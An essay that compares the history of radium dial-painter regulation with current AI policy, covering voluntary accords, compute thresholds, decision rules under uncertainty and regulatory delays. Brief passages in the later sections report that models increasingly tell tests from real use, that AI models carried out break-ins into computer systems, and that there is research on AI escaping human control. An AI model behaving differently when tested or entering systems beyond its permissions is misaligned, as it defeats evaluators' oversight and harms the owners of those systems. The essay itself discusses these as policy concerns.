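No federal law required dial companies to follow the advice in Handbook 27, and compliance was patchy. Terrill and colleagues report that about 15 per cent of workers accumulated more than 0.1 microcuries even in the best conditions of 1943. In one survey, breath samples exceeded the permitted level for 30 per cent of workers employed for less than a year and 60 per cent of the others. People who worked near the painters but never touched the paint could also take in a good part of the permitted amount from airborne dust.

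These workers were still far safer than the women in Orange had been. Terrill and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of the radium a person swallows stays fixed in the body, so a person would reach the limit by swallowing ten microcuries. Frederick Hoffman estimated that a dial painter in Orange swallowed at least 15 micrograms of radioactive material a week, which would have put her over the 1941 limit in her first week.

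The disease began to decline long before Handbook 27. *Radium in Humans* reports no cancer caused by radium in anyone who started dial painting after 1925, 16 years before the limit. The end of lip-pointing must explain most of that, but the record for later workers is also incomplete. Researchers never measured most of them, including 1,533 people at a single plant, U.S. Radium's in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania. The limit may have mattered most during the war, when several thousand people, many of them new to the trade, worked with luminous paint. *Radium in Humans* finds that people hired in those years took in no more radium than those hired just before.

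A limit has to be checked, and factories could do that by testing workers' breath for radon. The Bureau of Standards made thousands of radon measurements on breath and ore samples during and after the war. Federal licensing did not cover radium itself. In 1954 anyone could still buy it on the open market without a formal application, and Congress did not give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over radium-226 until 2005.

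The American government's main agreement with AI companies is also voluntary. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

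The auditors may therefore start work before they have a standard to apply. Ives and Knowles likewise measured radium in workers in 1929 without an agreed level to compare it with. That level was set almost 12 years later, whereas the AI auditors should have their standard within weeks. But the radium standard was a single number that a factory could check by testing a flask of a worker's breath. Standards for internal controls describe how a company should supervise its own work, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether the company has met them.

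The Accord fits the prediction about voluntary limits well, but it fits the prediction about a buyer only loosely. The federal government buys AI and wants American companies to keep building it. But the Navy wanted one product for its own use and could withdraw its orders from a careless plant. Most demand for AI comes from businesses and private users, who have much less influence over how a developer runs its laboratories.

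### Counting what goes in

The radium industry also limited the amount of paint in each worker's booth. The limit protected her from gamma rays, and a manager could enforce it by counting bottles. It worked because a gram of a given paint always gives off practically the same amount of radiation.

Several AI laws use a comparable measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53 later that year, and New York used it in its own law on frontier models. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10^25 operations.

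These laws count against the prediction that limits stay voluntary for a long time, since binding rules followed the first company policies within a few years. One practical reason for counting operations was that a developer can estimate the number before training begins, but cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists.

Developers can build a more capable model each year with the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with about 5 × 10^23, less than a two-hundredth as many. A fixed limit on operations would therefore allow more capable models each year, just as a fixed limit on bottles of luminous paint would allow more radioactivity if the paint became six times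 as radioactive each year.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model above that threshold, but not when it releases a more capable model below it. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, so some of the law still applies to it. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

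Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so counting operations may remain a useful way to decide which companies to watch, but it is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. The radium committee instead limited the amount of radium in the body, which stayed closely related to the injury even when the paint or painting method changed.

### From radium to plutonium

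During the war, the Manhattan Project began producing plutonium, which, like radium, settles in bone and gives off alpha particles. Nobody had yet been injured by it, so scientists had no human cases from which to derive a limit. According to Loutit, they used the radium limit as a reference for plutonium and other new substances that collect in bone.

To set a limit for a new radioactive substance, researchers gave it to some animals and radium to others, and compared the amounts that did the same damage. They then applied that ratio to the human limit for radium, which was 0.1 microcuries. For example, if a substance did the same damage as radium at a fifth of the radioactivity, its limit in people would be 0.02 microcuries.

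Scientists needed the ratio because animals and people differ in their sensitivity. In 1944 Evans and his colleagues reported that rats needed 150 times as much radium per unit of body weight as people to develop the same chronic symptoms, so a limit taken directly from rats would have been far too high. Using a ratio removes that error, as long as rats and people respond to the two substances in the same proportion. The 27 cases therefore supported limits for substances that none of those people had swallowed. Evans concluded that even a few measurements on people were worth more than the most elaborate animal experiments.

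### Is there a harmless amount?

The committee called its figure a "tolerance level", then the term for an amount believed to do no harm. Scientists later renamed it the "maximum permissible body burden", which means only that the amount is allowed. The two names reflect a disagreement that continues today. Some researchers think radiation causes no cancer below a threshold dose. Others think the risk is proportional to the dose, so that only a dose of zero carries no risk, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model.

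The linear and threshold models are hard to tell apart at low doses. Suppose 30 per cent of people with 10 microcuries of radium developed a bone tumour. The linear model would predict tumours in 0.3 per cent of people with 0.1 microcuries, or three in a thousand, while a model with a threshold above that dose would predict none. By 1970, researchers in Boston and Chicago had studied only about 700 people between them, with radium burdens of every size.

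Evans's group at MIT had followed 496 of those people and found 37 tumours, 28 in bone and nine in tissue next to it. The group argued that as the dose fell, tumours became rarer much faster than a straight line would predict, and that this justified the 1941 limit. The Chicago researchers' results looked more linear, but this depended heavily on one patient, who had only 0.17 microcuries and a growth in the upper jaw that some pathologists denied was a cancer. Without that patient, the Chicago results were also consistent with a threshold, at around half a microgram.

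In 1967 a British researcher named Hems argued from the published American reports that the relationship was linear. The Americans replied sharply with a list of his errors. Loutit agreed that Hems had made mistakes but thought nobody had ruled out a linear relationship. He added that the people with the most radium had died early, which made it hard to compare them fairly with the others. Outsiders also could not see the individual records. He doubted that anyone could settle the question until the whole group had died.

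Regulators adopted the linear model as a cautious working rule, along with the principle that employers should keep exposures as low as they reasonably can. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down petitions to abandon the model. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he called the model unsound and told the Commission to reconsider it and the principle. He asked for fixed dose limits instead, and for final rules within 18 months. The Department of Energy dropped the principle for its own operations in January 2026.

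An order can change the rule an agency applies, but it adds no evidence about small doses. Data on the dial workers could still add some. The long-running study of them ended in the early 1990s after its funding declined, and its staff debated whether to destroy the written records and X-rays. The records survived on microfilm. Martinez and colleagues are now using them to estimate each worker's dose and are tracing deaths up to 2019. At the last follow-up, 30 years earlier, most of the workers were still alive. Nearly all have since died, which Loutit had said was necessary for an answer.

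The answer may still be incomplete. If all 3,276 workers had carried exactly 0.1 microcuries, the linear model above would predict about ten extra bone tumours. Researchers would probably notice these because bone cancer is so rare. They would have little chance of noticing ten extra breast or lung cancers among the hundreds of cancer deaths expected in a group that size.

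## How much proof is enough to act

Regulators limited small doses of radiation without waiting for proof that such doses cause cancer. Other bodies had far stronger evidence about large doses of radium and still did little for the people radium had injured. The amount and kind of proof each body required before acting depended largely on the question it had to answer.

### Danger, fault and false claims

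| Body | What it accepted as proof | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Radioactive material in two dead workers and in the breath of five living ones | Danger: did radium cause the disease? | Martland described a new disease in 1925 |
| New Jersey legislature | Doctors' reports of cases among dial painters | Danger: does this work cause this disease? | Radium necrosis joined the disease schedule in March 1926 |
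| Federal Trade Commission | False statements by the seller and, from May 1931, harm to competitors | False claims | Order against Bailey's advertising in December 1931 |
| Federal court in New Jersey | What the company and scientists knew between 1917 and 1920 | Fault | Ruling for U.S. Radium in 1935 |
| Standards committee | Radium measurements and symptoms in 27 people | Danger: how much is too much? | Limit of 0.1 micrograms in 1941 |

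New Jersey's legislature acted before the specialists agreed. It amended the compensation law about three months after Martland's article appeared in December 1925, following a campaign by the Consumers' League (New Jersey Women's History). According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, Samuel Lind, Herman Schlundt, Frederick Flinn and a Dr Pohle still disagreed with Martland at the time, though they later agreed with him. The legislators could accept weaker proof partly because the amendment required so little of employers. It did not cover women who were already ill, and its short deadlines excluded most later victims.

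Irene La Porte's case met some of these thresholds but not others. Martland found radium in her bones at autopsy in 1931, which was enough for a physician to conclude that her work had killed her. The judge who heard her husband's lawsuit accepted that dial painting had been a "pernicious and frightful occupational hazard", but he had to decide what the company knew before 1921, which an autopsy ten years later could not establish. The compensation law would not have helped her either, because she fell ill years after leaving the plant. The FTC had no reason to intervene, since the paint glowed as its maker promised. But the 1941 committee could have used a careful measurement of her skeleton without asking whether anyone was at fault.

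The FTC could also act against a false claim without any evidence of danger. On 14 December 1922, it issued a complaint against two men for selling fake radium, which led to the 7th Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kay* (1929). Amelia Maggia had died three months before the complaint, after swallowing real radium. The FTC could pursue sellers of fake radium, which could not cause radium poisoning, more easily than an honest seller of real radium.

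### A rule for deciding

A simple rule shows how much proof a particular measure needs. Let p be the probability that a harm is real, H the size of the harm if it is, e the share of it that the measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when:

p × H × e > C

Dividing both sides by H × e gives p > C ÷ (H × e). The right-hand side is the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost. This threshold depends on the measure as well as the danger.

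At the start of 1923, a chemist advising the state had just blamed radium for the jaw disease. Suppose a manager in Orange thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the chemist is right. If he is, the paint will injure another 100 workers unless somebody acts. Each of the five women received a lump sum of $10,000 in 1928, and at that amount per injury, H is $1 million. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

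| | Ending lip-pointing | Closing the plants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm prevented (e) | 80% | 100% |
| Cost (C) | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected harm prevented at p = 30% | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Worth doing at p = 30%? | Yes | No |
| Lowest p at which it is worth doing | 2.5% | 60% |

No single threshold works for both measures. If the manager required 60 per cent for both, at 59 per cent he would let lip-pointing continue to save $20,000, while expecting it to cause $472,000 of preventable harm. If he applied the 2.5 per cent threshold to both, he could close the plants at a cost of $600,000 to prevent an expected $25,000 of harm.

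Banning lip-pointing also weakens the case for closing the plants, because closure could then prevent only the remaining fifth of the harm. Preventing that fifth is worth $200,000 even if the manager is certain that radium is harmful, and closure would cost $580,000 more than the ban. The real industry followed roughly this course, largely giving up lip-pointing but keeping the paint.

The $10,000 figure is what U.S. Radium paid to avoid a ruling, so it probably undervalues a life. At $50,000 per injury, the thresholds drop to 0.5 per cent for ending lip-pointing and 12 per cent for closing the plants. The rule also counts costs and harms as if the same person bore both. In Orange, the painters bore the harm and the company would have borne the cost, which helps explain why managers tried to save paint by taking away the cloths used to shape brushes.

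*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly proposes that an assessor should justify the standard of evidence by considering how severe an error would be, who it would harm, whether it could be reversed, and what alternatives exist.

Estimating p is a scientific question, while deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk is a political one. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* traces this distinction to a 1983 National Academy of Sciences study. The study separated risk assessment from risk management because mixing them let officials adjust the science to suit a policy, or present a policy choice as a scientific finding. The radium committee mixed them in 1941, when the same nine men reviewed the evidence of injury and chose the safety margin.

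### When it pays to wait

The manager could also study the paint before deciding. Suppose a study takes a year, costs $10,000 and will show for certain whether the paint is dangerous, but a tenth of the harm becomes impossible to prevent while it runs. The table gives the expected gain from each choice at p = 30 per cent, treating the two measures as separate decisions.

| Choice | Ending lip-pointing | Closing the plants |
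|---|---|---|
| Act now | $220,000 | −$300,000 |
| Study for a year, then act only if the paint is dangerous | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Wait a year without a study, then act | $196,000 | −$330,000 |
| Never act | $0 | $0 |

For the decision whether to close the plants, the study is well worth its cost. There is a 30 per cent chance that it finds a danger, and closure would then prevent $900,000 of harm for $600,000, a gain of $300,000. The expected gain is therefore $90,000, or $80,000 after paying for the study. There is also a 70 per cent chance that the study would keep the manager from closing a safe plant. For the ban on lip-pointing, even a perfect study is not worth the delay, because an unnecessary ban would cost so little.

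For both measures, waiting without a study is worse than acting now. Delaying a ban on lip-pointing by a year causes $24,000 in expected harm, which is more than the ban would cost, and the manager learns nothing in the meantime.

The dial-painting industry spent its first years waiting in this way. The federal court's ruling records that by 1917 nobody had done experiments on the effects of dial painting, and nobody had examined patients years after they took radium internally and found late injuries. Doctors had been prescribing it since at least 1914, so by 1920 they could have tested some of those patients' breath for radon. The judge treated the lack of findings as evidence that the company could not have known of the danger. The company would have been in a weaker legal position if it had paid for such a study and found harm.

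A poor study can be worse than none if people trust it. The company's first inquiry, by the Life Extension Institute of New York, reported on 11 March 1924 that the workers it covered had only ordinary health problems. The Drinkers investigated the same plant that spring and blamed the plant for the workers' illness. A negative result should lower the estimated probability of harm only to the extent that the study would have detected any harm that existed.

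### The evidence dilemma in AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, does not recommend policies.

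The radium case suggests that the dilemma is much harder with expensive measures than with cheap ones. A manager in 1923 had good reason to hesitate before closing a plant, but hardly any reason to keep telling women to put brushes in their mouths. Bengio and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that waiting will produce good evidence about AI. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability, much as the Life Extension Institute missed radium poisoning.

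Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model, from process rules, which govern how developers do their work, such as a requirement to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

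This fits the decision rule, since process rules usually have a low C and help governments estimate p. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly treats weak evidence of AI systems escaping human control as grounds for outside assessments and incident reporting, rather than for dismissing the risk.

Much of the radium record supports Casper and colleagues. They warn that an untroubled start can mislead, and point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Arthur Roeder's argument that other factories had reported no illness had the same weakness, because the disease was slow and workers at a new factory would not yet be ill. Casper and colleagues also note that lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. U.S.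 Radium's lawyer made much the same argument when the Drinkers wanted to publish.

But New Jersey's experience also shows that reporting may not be enough. By early 1923 state officials had a physician's report of jaw disease and a chemist's correct suspicion that radium was the cause, but none of them followed up on the suspicion. Disclosure didn't always protect people either. William Bailey truthfully told his customers that Radithor contained radium, and many bought it for that reason.

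Casper and colleagues fear that calls for more evidence can serve as an excuse for delay, as they did for tobacco companies. They criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also object that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. That complaint is fair, but it does not make the argument wrong. Under the decision rule, an expensive measure does need a higher p, as closing the plants did.

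The dispute is narrower than it looks. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The report recommends several of the measures that Casper and colleagues want, including outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful incidents. It also argues that evidence should include simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as well as injuries that have already happened. Its example is that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

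Scientists had two conflicting theories about what radium does in the body. The early suggestion that it could settle in bone was correct. But most specialists accepted what Dr E. Bellingham Smith had written in 1912, that insoluble radium salts, like the one in the paint, pass directly through the bowel. A government relying on expert prediction in 1920 would probably have concluded that dial painting was safe. The disagreement could have justified testing some workers, which would have been cheap, but not closing the industry.

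Who supplies the evidence matters too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that reaches US agencies through public comments on possible AI rules. It uses the term "issue advocate" for a contributor who supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the options. Flinn did this for U.S. Radium, and an official with no data of his own would have struggled to tell him from a neutral expert.

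### Early rules that do harm

Some critics of early regulation worry less about its immediate cost than about how long a bad rule can last. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, uses SB 1047 as an example. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Analysts expected the cost of that much training to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would soon have exempted models as large as the ones it was written for. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold. An earlier draft also covered models that performed as well as those above the compute threshold, but legislators removed that clause because technology companies opposed it.

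The article places the bill in a long line of flawed first attempts at regulation. It argues that the steamboat safety laws Congress passed in 1838, 1852 and 1871 failed to prevent the harm they addressed, and that the Red Flag Acts, which restricted early motor vehicles, caused harm. It recommends giving regulators technical expertise, central oversight and the power to update rules.

Flawed early rules lasted in the radium case too. New Jersey took five years to widen its 1926 amendment, and Congress took 32 to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Both laws, like the AMA's minimum strength for radon water, addressed problems people could see at the time, such as a weak product or a diseased jaw. A legislature could make the same mistake with AI if it wrote a law that covered the first widely reported type of injury but left out injuries that develop more slowly.

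Limits on radiation exposure have a better record. According to Lambert's *Radiation*, a Boston dentist named William Rollins was urging doctors to shield their X-ray tubes in the first years of the twentieth century. He considered the shielding adequate if a photographic plate outside the tube did not fog within seven minutes. He had no way of knowing whether that made the tube safe, but anyone who followed his advice would have received less radiation. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a limit for X-ray exposure that Lambert equates to very roughly 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the modern limit for workers. Mutscheller's limit was far too high because scientists were trying to prevent burns and did not yet expect cancers to appear years afterward. Later committees usually made the limits stricter.

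An early limit was therefore useful even when the number was wrong, as long as it reduced exposure and somebody could revise it. The AMA's minimum failed the first condition because it encouraged people to take more. Doing nothing can also have lasting effects. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the internet's designers built it for a small group of trusted users and left security weaknesses that remained long after the public joined.

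### When nobody can estimate the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks) is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to learn from. This objection, which Casper and colleagues quote, applies to the decision rule itself.

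The manager in 1923 also had few past cases, and he could not have defended an estimate of 30 per cent. But to decide about lip-pointing, he needed only a rough judgment of whether the probability was above 2.5 per cent. He could have made that judgment because former painters had an unexplained jaw disease, a chemist suspected the paint, and doctors already knew that radium could burn skin and kill patients.

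It would not be enough for an extreme harm. If H were a million times larger, closing the plants would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.00006 per cent, and nobody could say whether the true probability was above or below that. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable rate even for more ordinary failures of high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion. Many uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive such a rate.

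People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe could still agree to require incident reports, because almost any estimate of that chance would justify the cost. The same reasoning cannot settle whether to stop training more powerful models, because a small change in an estimate nobody can check would reverse the answer.

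## How long each step took

New Jersey changed its compensation law five months after Harrison Martland described radium poisoning, while Congress gave a federal agency authority over radium almost eighty years after his description. Regulators can therefore look quick or slow depending on which interval is chosen. A regulatory lag is the time between a starting event and an official response, so it means little unless both are named and dated.

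### The radium intervals

The table measures time from three starting events. One is when dial painting began on a large scale, in 1917. The month is uncertain, so that column gives whole years.

| Event | Date | Since large-scale use (1917) | Since first known death | Since diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known death: Amelia Maggia | September 1922 | 5 years | | |
| Diagnosis: Martland describes the disease | October 1925 | 8 years | 3 years 1 month | |
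| First legal change: New Jersey compensates radium necrosis | March 1926 | 9 years | 3 years 6 months | 5 months |
| Lip-pointing largely over | January 1927 | 10 years | 4 years 4 months | 1 year 3 months |
| Numerical limit on radium in the body | May 1941 | 24 years | 18 years 8 months | 15 years 7 months |
| Federal authority over radium | August 2005 | 88 years | 82 years 11 months | 79 years 10 months |

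Counting from 1913, when Sabin von Sochocky first made the paint for sale, would add four years to every figure in the 1917 column. Maggia's death in 1922 is an awkward starting point because nobody knew that radium had killed her until chemists examined her bones in 1927. A fairer starting point for judging the state government is 30 January 1923, when a chemist advising it wrote that he suspected radium. The diagnosis came two years and nine months after that letter, and lip-pointing continued for almost four years after it.

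Some of the end dates make the authorities look faster than they were. Almost nobody received compensation under the 1926 amendment, because its deadlines excluded most victims. The Energy Policy Act of 8 August 2005 put concentrated sources of radium-226 under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the Federal Register's *Requirements for Expanded Definition of Byproduct Material* (2007). The NRC then had to write regulations and take over from the states in phases. Chang, an NRC official, writes that it did not have full oversight in every state until August 2009.

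Lip-pointing largely ended within about two years of the diagnosis, though the exact date is uncertain. Coursey writes that the practice effectively stopped after 1926, but the Public Health Service found enough radium in one later recruit to suggest that some painters continued it.

The limit took almost sixteen years because scientists first had to measure small amounts of radium in living people and find out which of them fell ill. To ban lip-pointing, a manager had to know only that swallowing paint was dangerous, and a supervisor could see whether the painters obeyed.

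But lack of knowledge does not explain every slow response. The American Medical Association endorsed radium drinks until 1932, about seven years after the diagnosis.

### What caused the delays

Radium had to build up in the bones and destroy tissue before anyone fell ill. That process took up most of the five years before the first death, and no government could have shortened it.

The delay between exposure and disease also affected the first exposure limits, which made no allowance for later cancers, although Lambert dates the first bone cancer among the dial painters to 1923. Researchers eventually studied 55 bone cancers among nearly 3,000 women.

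The wait for a limit was mostly due to missing measurements. The Public Health Service began its survey more than three and a half years after the diagnosis and took about as long again to publish the full results. Almost twelve of the sixteen years had passed when Robley Evans published a more dependable measurement method in 1937. The last four years had more to do with a lack of demand for a limit, until the Navy asked for one.

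Concealment probably delayed the diagnosis less than its notoriety suggests. U.S. Radium had the Drinkers' report by June 1924, and Martland found radium in two bodies a year later, so suppressing the report can explain at most about a year of the delay. That year still mattered to painters who were swallowing paint. If von Sochocky knew of the injuries while the women were at work, as he reportedly admitted, this estimate is too low.

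Legal rules delayed compensation more than prevention. Dial painters were suing by June 1925, but no court decided until December 1935 whether the time limit barred their claims. Lip-pointing had largely stopped nine years before that ruling.

The fifth cause was divided authority. State labour and health agencies stopped lip-pointing, according to the NRC, but they had no power outside their own states. When New Jersey's labour department ordered U.S. Radium to "comply or close", the company closed and moved elsewhere. Federal agencies mostly left radium to the states and limited themselves to studies, conferences and voluntary advice.

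Congress kept this arrangement after the war. NRC's *Radium Part II* describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission control of isotopes made in reactors but left natural radioactive materials to the states. The same isotope could fall under different regulators depending on where it came from. State radiation officers began asking for federal control of radium in the late 1960s. In 1985 the NRC asked for authority over radium waste disposal, but Congress did not act, partly because it could not decide which agency should regulate radium and oversee the cleanup.

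Congress acted in 2005 because of terrorism. Experts had warned since the 1990s that someone could put stolen radioactive material in a "dirty bomb", and the attacks of 11 September 2001 strengthened support for national controls. Radium products had disappeared from shops by the 1970s, and the new law dealt largely with a danger that nobody had in mind in 1925. The eighty-year interval is therefore a poor measure of how long Congress took to respond to the dial painters.

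### The AI intervals

ChatGPT's release is a reasonable counterpart to the military orders of 1917, because both began mass use of a technology that already existed. The first reported death involved a different product, an app called Chai. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app.

| Event | Date | Months since ChatGPT's release | Months since first reported death |
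|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | | |
| First reported death linked to a chatbot | March 2023 | 4 | |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 | 16 |
| Megan Garcia files the first widely reported US suit over such a death | October 2024 | 23 | 19 |
| California's governor signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 34 | 30 |
| SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 37 | 33 |
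| President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 29 September 2026 | 46 | 42 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 49 | 45 |
| EU duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 60 | 56 |
| EU duties apply to high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2028 | 68 | 64 |

The table has no row for a diagnosis. Martland showed in 1925 that radium caused the dial painters' disease, but researchers have not shown that chatbots raise the number of suicides. The figures in the last column are therefore counted from a suspicion, and would all be 11 months shorter if counted from the death of Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, in February 2024.

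Most of these laws were not responses to the deaths either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and SB 53 concerns much larger catastrophes. The closest match to New Jersey's 1926 amendment is SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. It came about 20 months after Setzer's death, while the amendment came three and a half years after Maggia's.

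Legislators have moved faster on AI than on radium, but a law may not apply until years after it passes. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July. The first of these rules will now apply 40 months after the Act came into force, instead of 24. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

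One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed to assess their compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The radium investigators would have recognised this problem. But the same regulation banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent. That ban starts in December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. As with lip-pointing, legislators could quickly stop a practice that was easy to recognise, while duties that depended on measurement had to wait.

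New York's law also changed before it applied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most changes brought the law into line with California's. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the governor's more cautious approach to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties.

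### Federal and state authority over AI

Authority over AI is also divided. The federal government left radium to the states, but it has tried to restrain state AI laws even though it does not yet have a binding safety law of its own for frontier developers. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

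Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would override state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would in return impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026. If Congress overrides the states first and agrees on federal duties later, some developers could face fewer binding rules in the meantime than they do now.

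The administration's voluntary accord with AI companies covers board oversight, audits and internal controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Part of it came only four months after Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins by its models. On 3 December the companies agreed to announce, by the end of the month, a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

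Three of the other causes of delay also exist for AI. One is missing measurements, which affect more than the European standards. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI laboratories. It proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Companies can also withhold evidence that outsiders have already examined, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of what METR had found most informative. Courts have also not yet settled who is liable when a chatbot contributes to a death.

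Only some harms from AI develop slowly, as radium poisoning did. A computer break-in does its damage at once, but dependence on a chatbot could take as long to recognise as radium poisoning.

### Rules written for last year's models

The delay in setting a radium limit harmed workers, but it did not make the limit less accurate. Radium had not changed, so Evans could use evidence from people who had swallowed it in the 1920s to protect people who would handle it in the 1940s. AI models change much faster than legislatures work, so evidence from older models may not apply to the ones in use when a law passes.

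In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

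If a legislator in October 2025 had exempted AI agents that do freelance work from a safety rule because they failed at 39 jobs out of 40, the exemption would have been reasonable. An agent that can hardly finish a job for an honest client is unlikely to be much use to a criminal. But by November 2026 the unchanged exemption would have covered an agent that succeeded at two jobs in five, and the original reason for it would no longer have applied.

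Rules can also become outdated because they require too little of the people who supervise AI. When nearly all of an AI agent's work is bad, a company has to check all of it and will probably give the agent little responsibility. As more of the work becomes acceptable, employees have more reason to trust it and less patience for checking it. A law that required only "human review" would still apply, but the review might be much less careful than before.

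This matters for catastrophic risks because models' limited ability has been a safeguard, as METR's reviewers concluded about Anthropic's models. A government that treated limited ability as a lasting reason not to regulate would be relying on the safeguard most likely to disappear.

The jump in the Remote Labor Index score shows that AI abilities can change substantially between a law's signing and the day it takes effect. The RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after it was first signed, and the postponed EU duties will have waited about three times as long as the score took to rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. The jump does not mean that AI became 16 times as dangerous. It comes from one test, and Anthropic's comparison gave about 21 per cent to two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ability at freelance work may also rise faster or slower than the ability to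 break into a network.

Some of a rule's targets can fall outside it before it takes effect. New York adopted California's threshold for training operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold before New York's law took effect. The largest may still be above it, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. If so, the laws still cover the models most likely to be dangerous.

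Some rules, such as a duty to report incidents or a ban on punishing whistleblowers, should last longer because they do not depend on how capable a model is. Legislators can also let an agency update the details. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

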